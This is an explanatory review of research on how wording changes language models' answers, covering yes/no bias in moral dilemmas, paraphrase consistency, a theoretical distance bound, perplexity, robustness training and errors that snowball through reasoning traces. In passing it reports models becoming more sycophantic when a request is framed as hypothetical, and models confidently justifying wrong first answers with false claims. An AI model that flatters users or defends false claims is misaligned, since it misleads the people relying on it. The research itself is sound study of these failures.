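A model that says "yes" to each question half the time has a = u = 0.5, so its lean and bias are both zero. It has no view, and the wording doesn't affect it. A model that always says "no" also has a lean of zero, but its bias is −1. A model that says "yes" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time has a lean of 0.8 and no bias.

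Parikh's data allow a similar check, because only one of two options can be the better choice. With both options in the prompt and no tag, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "yes" to 79% of the questions. The "yes" rates for the two options in a typical pair therefore add up to 158%, when they should total at most 100%, so the model must often have rated each option better than the other.

An early test of this kind, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), used personality questionnaires. It reversed the meaning of each question and the order of the options, and replaced the answer labels "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false". *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) gave positive and negated versions of the same instruction to 14 models that judge text. Their verdicts changed considerably, and some model families leaned towards agreement while others leaned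 towards rejection.

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, a tendency called acquiescence bias and estimated at about 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, but concluded that in English the models are biased towards "no", whether that answer signals agreement or disagreement.

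Braun's counts support this conclusion only for the questions about agreement, where all five models said "no" more often than their choices between the two options would predict. For the questions about disagreement, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model had chosen "void" or its equivalent. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means calling the clause valid. Gemma, for example, chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,985 times and the second 409 times, so if it were consistent, it would have said "no" to 2,985 of the questions about disagreement. It said "no" to 1,605, which is more than 409 but far fewer than 2,985.

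The "yes" counts show the same problem more directly. Each model answered two opposite versions of 3,394 English questions, so its "yes" answers across both versions should add up to 3,394.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
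| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

On this pair of questions, four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Double negatives may have confused the models, since even people find it hard to interpret a "no" to a question about disagreement. The experiment shows that these models often give conflicting answers to opposite questions, but not that they generally prefer "no".

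### Moral dilemmas with "yes" and "no" exchanged

The best-known evidence of a bias towards "no" comes from moral dilemmas. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in two studies. The first used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people.

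That result alone is ambiguous, because a model that tends to say "no" will appear to prefer inaction if every question asks whether to act. The second study, with 490 participants, therefore also varied the phrasing while keeping the physical action the same. In an invented example, "Do you report your colleague?" and "Do you keep quiet about your colleague?" offer the same choice, but "yes" to one means "no" to the other. The preference for inaction remained. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so their advice could reverse with the phrasing. The human participants had no such bias. According to 404 Media, the paper suggests that companies may introduce or amplify the bias when they fine-tune models to behave well.

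A model may answer "no" for several reasons, however. It may favour the word "no", favour the option that comes last in "Answer yes or no", or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these tendencies in 1.35 million trials with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The trials used 20 dilemmas that overlap with those of Cheung and colleagues. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, and put "yes" first in half of the trials and "no" first in the other half. In further trials, Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant "yes".

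With reasoning switched off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything. Its bias was −0.91 on the −1 to 1 scale of the formula above. About −0.70 of this came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. These figures rest on fewer usable replies than planned, but the effect is very large. Switching on reasoning moved the bias 0.70 towards zero.

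GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had the opposite problem. At its lowest reasoning setting, its yes/no answers looked almost unbiased, at −0.08. When it answered with letters instead, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this preference in the yes/no version. Claude Sonnet 5, which often called both options better in Parikh's data, also favoured the affirmative answer in Huang's. Asking a question both ways can reveal a contradiction, but a balanced result doesn't prove that the format has no effect.

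The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. When it clearly favoured one course of action, it usually gave the same verdict under both wordings. A test made up only of easy cases could therefore make a very suggestible model look consistent.

### Claims about a model's opinions and values

Researchers and journalists often ask a model a yes/no question and report the answer as its opinion. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested how stable such answers are, using 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. Five models, all old by late 2026, had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither" at temperature zero. For the three most consistent models, about 90% of the answers matched the most common answer to the same question.

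A model can also be highly consistent because it gives nearly every question the same answer. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore measured the agreement between answers to the original questions and answers to the paraphrases using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

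Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. One original question was whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase was whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who thinks free university is fair but too expensive could answer "no" to the original and "yes" to the paraphrase. The study therefore probably overstates how often the models contradicted themselves.

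*BiAxisBias* (2026) controlled meaning more closely. It used five wordings to ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and banned words such as "true" and "acceptable", which would turn the question into one about facts or morals. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of model-statement pairs. Two different wordings led to different answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for two identical prompts. Eight models are too few to establish that this difference would hold for models in general.

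Wording can also affect alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. In mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing 14 models with 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes of tone. They measured honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy, and had other models score the replies. They found no clear sign that larger models were more consistent or that deeper changes had larger effects, though they had expected both. Most effects varied by model and by test.

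Sycophancy scores did rise consistently when the participants presented a request as hypothetical. The rise was smaller in more capable models, though this trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. The sycophancy test had only three original prompts, and the other two tests had two each, so the result may be specific to those prompts. A hypothetical frame also changes the request somewhat, since going along with a thought experiment is different from endorsing a real plan.

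A single yes/no answer is thus weak evidence for a claim such as "this model opposes assisted dying", especially if the model is close to undecided. Models may still have stable views that can be measured in other ways. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, under 24 variations of wording and format, and state a decision in their own words. Two other models then classified the free-text decisions. They agreed on 99.3% of them and never assigned a decision to opposite sides. The free-text decisions correlated strongly with the ratings (median 0.87 across the dilemmas). These views were therefore stable when the form of the question changed, but they might still shift if the dilemma itself were reworded, since its text stayed fixed.

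## Why equivalent wordings lead to different outputs

Liu and Chu used calculus to work out how far apart a model's probabilities can be for two prompts with the same meaning. Other researchers have theorized that a model does better with phrasings that are common in its training data.

### The distance between two prompts

At each layer, the model represents a prompt as an ordered list of numbers, a vector that Liu and Chu call h. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the list has about 3,000 entries. We can also treat a vector as a point in space and measure the distance between two prompts' vectors, h₀ and h₁.

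The remaining layers act as a function that takes h and returns the log probability of a particular next token y, such as the letter of the correct option. The slope of this function at h₀ gives an estimate of its value at h₁, just as the slope of a path gives an estimate of the height a few steps ahead. This estimate is the first-order Taylor expansion:

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

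Here g is the gradient, a vector that records how fast the log probability changes as each entry of h changes. The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result cannot be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so, to the same approximation:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the size of the change in log probability, which Liu and Chu define as prompt sensitivity. On the right, ‖g‖ is the length, or norm, of the gradient, and ‖h₁ − h₀‖ is the distance between the prompts. If either is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token almost the same probability.

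With made-up values of 0.02 for the gradient norm and 70 for the distance, the log probability could change by up to 1.4. Since e^1.4 is about 4.06, the token's probability could rise from 20% to about 81%.

### What Liu and Chu measured

The experiments used 11 models and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. Each question appeared in 12 templates, which are the fixed words around a question, such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset this growth, so the upper bound rose, as it did in the other models.

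For comparison, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on small photographs. The classifier's representations of images in the same class grew more similar through the first three of its four stages, then less similar in the last. The classifier was more accurate when these representations clustered more tightly in the third stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models lack this clustering and have to learn each phrasing separately, so training may not fit every phrasing equally well.

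They also ranked rewordings by the distance they produce. Typing errors usually moved a prompt furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. A typing error can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. Moving an instruction from the end of the template to the beginning had a larger effect than small changes to its last sentence. Such shifts in position matter more than synonyms according to the paper's main text, but less according to an appendix. Because the ranking is based on distance rather than on how often answers changed, it shows which rewordings are riskiest only if distance is a good guide to sensitivity.

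The evidence for that is limited. Within each model family, models with a higher bound also scored higher on an existing measure of how often correctness changes between prompts. But each family had only two or three models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. A template can change the scores a lot without changing the answer, so this finding doesn't mean that the template usually decides the answer. If one template gives options A and B scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 8, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B in both cases. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, and others do neither, which could easily raise or lower the scores of all the letters together.

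In a final test, Liu and Chu set the distance to zero by replacing one prompt's vector, partway through the model's layers, with the vector from an equivalent prompt. They then let the remaining layers run as usual. The table shows the average difference in log probability between the two prompts for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, and the corresponding ratio of probabilities.

| Point of replacement | Difference in log probability | Ratio |
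|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in every model and on every benchmark, and Liu and Chu take this to confirm that distance causes sensitivity. But the replacement also puts information from the second prompt into the processing of the first, so the output should move towards the second prompt's output whatever caused the original difference, especially when few layers remain. A stricter test would move the vector the same distance in other directions and check whether the output changed as much.

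### Weaknesses of the distance argument

The actual change may be far smaller than the upper bound. The dot product in the Taylor expansion equals ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line from one prompt to the other. In the illustration, the full change of 1.4 occurs only if the two directions coincide. If they are at right angles, the estimated change is zero, however far apart the prompts are. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. The change in log probability would then be about 0.025, which alters the token's probability by less than 3%. A model could therefore represent equivalent prompts far apart and still answer them alike, as long as they differ in directions that don't affect the answer.

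The first-order approximation is also doubtful at large distances, because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the distance or faster. If the slope in the illustration changed by 0.001 per unit of distance, the next term would be ½ × 0.001 × 70² = 2.45, which is more than the bound of 1.4, so the true change could exceed the bound. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

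The comparison with the image classifier uses distances on different scales. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling. Unscaled vectors often grow longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between them even if their directions stay the same.

The largest model had about 4 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found a different pattern in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a somewhat larger model that takes both images and text. The study fitted transformations that convert the model's activations under one prompt into its activations under another, then tested whether a transformation fitted to a paraphrase also worked for the original wording. The transformations held across paraphrases better in the later layers,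 while the earlier layers were more sensitive to the surface form of the prompt. This test used only three paraphrases of a single question about artistic style. The result may be compatible with growing distances between the paraphrases' activations, since the activations can preserve what the paraphrases have in common while spreading out in other directions.

A model can give different answers to two wordings even when its intermediate result is the same for both. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on a counting task with five wordings of the instruction. Two wordings produced the correct answer, 10, two produced 8, and the original produced 14. The researchers also read off the number that the model's internal state favoured just before layer 26. It favoured 10 for both the original wording, which produced 14,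 and a "how many" wording, which produced 10. For a third wording, it favoured 8, but the model answered 10. The researchers could not explain all five cases with a single mechanism.

### Phrasings that are common in training data

The distance argument doesn't predict which of two phrasings will work better. An older hypothesis does, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens:

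perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that prompts with lower perplexity work better because similar text appeared more often in training. They used perplexity as a stand-in for frequency because exact matches are rare. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared word for word in the training data of OPT, a family of models from Meta.

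That task was to sort news articles by topic. The largest OPT model was right 40.9% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the news prompts, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, but for film reviews and offensive tweets it was slightly positive and not statistically significant. The two quoted prompts are also not perfectly equivalent, because the model had to choose from a list of labels and only the second prompt mentions a label.

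Later tests gave less support to the idea that perplexity predicts performance. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found no definitive correlation between perplexity and performance in Llama models. Predictions of which prompts would work well, based on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-chat, were hardly more accurate than chance. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced the words in logic problems with invented ones, which raised perplexity from about 10 to 30. It concluded that perplexity does not reliably predict performance.

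Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, controlled meaning more carefully. They had a model rewrite school mathematics problems with common and with rare words, and estimated each version's frequency from the frequencies of its words. They kept the 738 pairs whose meaning all three annotators judged unchanged. Common wording raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

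For DeepSeek-V3, the gain is 59 problems. Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version, it also solved the common one. This is surprising, because run-to-run variation alone would normally produce a few exceptions. The instructions for the rare versions also asked for "more complex words", so the experiment doesn't separate rarity from difficulty. Still, frequency may help explain why synonyms lowered scores more than grammatical changes did in the study by Kostić and colleagues, since a phrase such as "Ladder of necessities" is much rarer than "Hierarchy of needs".

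In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They argue that training to predict the next word makes a model sensitive to the probabilities of the task, the correct output and the input. The output's probability mattered more than the input's. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences, so that the sentence was the input, it was right 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. In three other tasks, the input's probability made no significant difference. Rewording a question usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it mainly changes the input's probability, which has the weaker effect.

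A change of wording can matter more if it links the question to a familiar task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But they also improved when McCoy and colleagues added the uninformative sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", and familiarity with temperature conversion can't explain that improvement.

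Format also had a large effect. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% when written in words with alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Both explanations fit this result, because such spellings are rare in training data and are split into unusual tokens.

Training a model to reason reduces its sensitivity to probability but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most likely solutions and 47% of those with the least likely. It generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. These tests varied how likely the answer was, not how the question was worded, so they are only indirect evidence about rephrasing.

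The two explanations are compatible. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests two likely causes but doesn't test them: equivalent questions activate different parts of a model's internal representation, and models rely on surface patterns from training. If a model learns phrasings separately, as Liu and Chu argue, it has had fewer opportunities to learn the rare ones.

Neither account explains why the best phrasing so often depends on the question, a pattern that overall scores can hide. Sadrieh (2026) measured this effect in four models on 11 datasets for the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. On average, the gap between the best and worst templates was 54% smaller when comparing overall scores than when comparing question by question. A general ranking of templates, whether by distance or by average perplexity, therefore misses much of the sensitivity to wording.

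### Training models to be less sensitive

Sadrieh found that training a model on several phrasings of each question, all with the same correct answer, makes the phrasings partly work against each other. The gradients used in training show how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers it stores permanently. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings had gradients pointing in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which fits the finding that the early layers of LLaVA were more sensitive to surface form.

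Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values from all phrasings and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

In an invented example, three phrasings give +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5 for one parameter, and the first step keeps all three. Their ordinary average is about +0.13, but because their sum is positive, Prompt-TIES drops the −0.5 and averages the other two, which gives +0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes entries at random in the first step and scales up the rest.

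Sadrieh compared these methods with three other kinds of training. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, whose tasks and templates had not appeared in training. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of a model's scores on the same question across templates, averaged over questions it could answer under at least one template.

| Training method | What it does | Main result |
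|---|---|---|
| Shuffled phrasings | Mixes all phrasings at random | More accurate than other ways of scheduling the phrasings in three of four models, but no reliable fall in variance |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | Resolve conflicts between gradients | Variance roughly halved in the two small models |
| PPCL | Penalises differences between output probabilities | Best on Llama3.1-8B, but poor on the other models |
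| CoIN | Moves the vectors of equivalent inputs closer together | More stable than PPCL, but no better than simpler methods |

The new methods also gave the highest accuracy in Qwen3-0.6B, but they reduced accuracy somewhat in Llama3.2-1B. Greater consistency doesn't always mean more correct answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama3.2-1B had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

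The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and suspects that the new methods don't work well with it. Both larger models used LoRA and neither smaller one did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The larger models also reached much lower variance, below 0.03 at best, compared with about 0.06 for the smaller ones.

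CoIN's results are relevant to Liu and Chu's explanation. CoIN usually compares vectors taken at the end of the correct answer, but Sadrieh also tried comparing them at the end of the prompt, before the model begins to answer. Equivalent prompts then became much more similar to each other than to prompts with different questions. This gap in similarity was 0.61 in both small models, compared with 0.21 in one and 0.08 in the other under the usual form. Yet accuracy did not improve, and variance stayed the same or rose slightly. Making equivalent prompts more similar was therefore not enough to make the answers more consistent. This doesn't directly refute Liu and Chu, because CoIN changes the angles between vectors and they measured distances.

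After training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still large. Across all methods, it ranged from 34% of average performance in Llama3.1-8B to 57% in Llama3.2-1B. Part of the gap may come from the main score, which measured how closely an answer's wording matched a reference. When Sadrieh instead checked which listed option a model gave the highest probability, the gap narrowed in all four models. Sadrieh argues, however, that this method hides real differences in what a model writes. The thesis leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that could change a model's sensitivity to wording again.

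## How early steps fix the rest of an answer

Rewording a question changes how a model's answer is likely to begin. This matters more when the model can't recover from a bad beginning, and the leading chat models of 2023 usually could not. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions. More than 95% of the replies began with "Yes" or "No", and when that word was wrong, the model went on to justify it.

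### Answers that came before their reasons

The questions came in three sets of 500. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The last listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could use them to get from one city to another, which was never possible. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

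GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When Zhang and colleagues checked the models' other false claims this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They called this hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes a false claim because it fits an earlier mistake, even though the model would otherwise reject it.

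Researchers have proposed two reasons why a model may commit to a wrong answer early. People often say "yes" or "no" before explaining, and models learn the same habit. A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and according to a theoretical argument that relies on standard conjectures, testing a large number for primality takes more successive steps than this allows. The model's first word on such a question is therefore partly a guess, and since it stays in the context, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it.

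The recognition figures may be somewhat too high. The correct reply to the checking questions was always "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would seem good at spotting its own errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 wrongly said "yes" to more than half of the questions about senators and flights. The checks were also easier than the original questions, since it takes only one division to test whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. So GPT-4 may have been unable to get the original answer right in one word, even though it could reject its own explanation.

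Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the reasoning came before the answer. The errors about senators disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, now caused by an early mistake in the reasoning. Higher temperatures made little difference.

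### Errors at the start of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, so they rarely have to guess the answer in their first word, but this working, called a trace, can still start badly. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied this with problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They divided each trace at the word "Alternatively", which often introduces a new approach, and had the model answer from the first part alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. Hard problems make both answers more likely to be wrong, so this correlation doesn't show that a bad start causes a wrong final answer. The gap remained within groups of problems of roughly similar difficulty, but the groups were broad.

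An experiment by Liao and colleagues gives better evidence. They took correct solutions that a model had written and removed the sentences that stated the final answer. They left the rest unchanged in one version, and in the other they changed any remaining mention of the correct number by 1 or 10. They then placed each version at the start of a new trace, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue.

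| Model | Accuracy with the correct number (%) | Accuracy with the changed number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

Only the number differed, so it must have caused the drop. But the inserted text was an almost complete solution, and traces rarely begin that way. The experiment mainly shows that these two small models tend to accept a result that already appears in their own working.

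Liao and colleagues also built a test, LaBoR, from more natural mistakes. It pairs 53 competition problems with flawed openings written by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower (about two to six problems) than when they started afresh. The largest, Qwen3-235B, showed no drop. The researchers kept only openings from which two smaller DeepSeek models had failed to recover, so the test probably overstates the harm of a typical bad start. But even the best model solved only 47.2% of the problems, which limited how far scores could fall.

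The opening also predicts which traces are worth finishing. For each problem, Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, scored them with a separate model trained to judge reasoning, and continued only the best 16. The most common final answer among those 16 was about as accurate as the most common one among 64 full traces, and the method used less than 30% of the tokens.

### Recognising a bad start and recovering from it

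A model may fail to recover because it can't detect that anything is wrong. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and recovery separately in DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

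When asked, the larger models could almost always tell when reasoning was unrelated to a problem, such as a passage about photosynthesis in a problem about polynomials. But when Yang and colleagues inserted such passages at the start of the models' own traces, accuracy fell sharply. The largest drop, across all kinds of inserted text, was 92%. (Failing to correct an error in one's own output, but correcting it in someone else's, is known as the self-correction blind spot.) The models often failed to recognise reasoning with a wrong answer, even when asked. They were better at solving a problem from scratch than at judging whether an existing solution was right.

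Larger models did not always recover better. After only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures, and in 28 of them the model had continued with the unrelated topic. In nearly all 30, the model did reconsider something, but it was a detail within the wrong topic.

Adding an instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped more. It raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for wrong solutions and for complete solutions to an altered question, and by 0.02 to 0.13 in the other cases. Even with this gain, accuracy after complete solutions to an altered question was at most about half of what the models achieved from a clean start. Many of the inserted solutions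 ran all the way to a final answer, which probably made them harder to abandon than a short false start would be.

### Difficulty and position

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) suggests that where an error occurs matters less than how hard the question is for the model. Jia and Mu took correct step-by-step answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In arithmetic they altered a number or an operator. In other subjects they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were then wrong.

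| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU (school and university subjects) | BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma, the share of errors that led to a wrong answer rose by 37 percentage points from the easiest benchmark to the hardest. The position of the error made a difference of 11 points. An error a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. Part of this decline occurs because an earlier error leaves more steps in which the model can go wrong.

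The benchmarks differed in the kind of error inserted as well as in difficulty, so Jia and Mu compared similar errors. Wrong numbers spoiled 3.9% of Gemma's answers on GSM8K but 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BBH. Within MMLU, where the format is constant, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. They also attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty, but that calculation compares difficulty with the type of error and leaves out position.

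The BBH figure is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their rates were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the benchmarks ranked in the same order.

Difficulty may matter because a model doesn't need its written steps on an easy question. In 94.5% of the GSM8K cases, Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error, presumably because it could recompute the result from the question. In a long calculation, the written steps hold intermediate results that the model can't easily recompute, so an error in one of them carries into later steps.

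This could also help explain why the same DeepSeek model did so badly in the experiment by Liao and colleagues and so well here. Competition problems are much harder for it than GSM8K. The experiments also differed in where the error was, since Liao and colleagues put it in the trace, while Jia and Mu changed the model's visible answer, which comes after the trace.

### Whether models change course on their own

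Experiments that insert errors don't measure how often models correct themselves in ordinary use. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces, most of them from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to mark where a model gave up one strategy for another, which happened in about 6% of traces. On mathematics problems, the small model was right in 14.4% of traces with such a change and 32.7% of those without one.

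Much of that gap arises because models abandon strategies more often on problems they find hard. Among traces of the same problem, accuracy was still about 8 percentage points lower when the model changed strategy. The model may change strategy because its reasoning is already going badly.

A prompt to reconsider worked better. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." in a second attempt, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong. On cryptic crosswords, gains and losses almost cancelled out.

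*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of self-correction. It compares reasoning models with ordinary models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of responses, depending on the benchmark, and the ordinary models in 3% to 15%. In mathematics responses with a detected reasoning failure, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often, 24.5% of the time compared with 11.1% for the reasoning models.

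Nyandwi and colleagues also compared several traces of the same problem for one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. Traces with a self-correction reached the right answer 27 percentage points more often, the opposite of what d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found. The two studies used different models and counted different things. Repairing a slip counts as self-correction but not as a change of strategy, and it is more likely to help than changing strategy is. Nyandwi and colleagues' labels may also have made self-correction look more helpful than it was, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces.

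### How researchers find the moment of decision

A reasoning trace may go on for pages after the model has settled on an answer. To find out when it settles, researchers can use forced answering. They cut the trace after each sentence, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read the probabilities of the possible answers. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers computed in its layers. A probe doesn't interrupt the trace, but it may pick up information that the model never uses.

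Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering on three models. Let pᵢ be the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence i, with p₀ the value before any reasoning. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Suppose p₀ is 0.20 and the values after each of five sentences are 0.24, 0.22, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95. The third sentence adds 0.68 and no other adds more than 0.04, so the boundary is at the third sentence.

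Every trace has a largest rise in probability, though it may not stand out from the others. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's. After the boundary, the probability stayed high, even though the text often still contained doubts and rechecks of the result.

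Before the boundary, the model sometimes made a confident guess that differed from its final answer. Traces with such a guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

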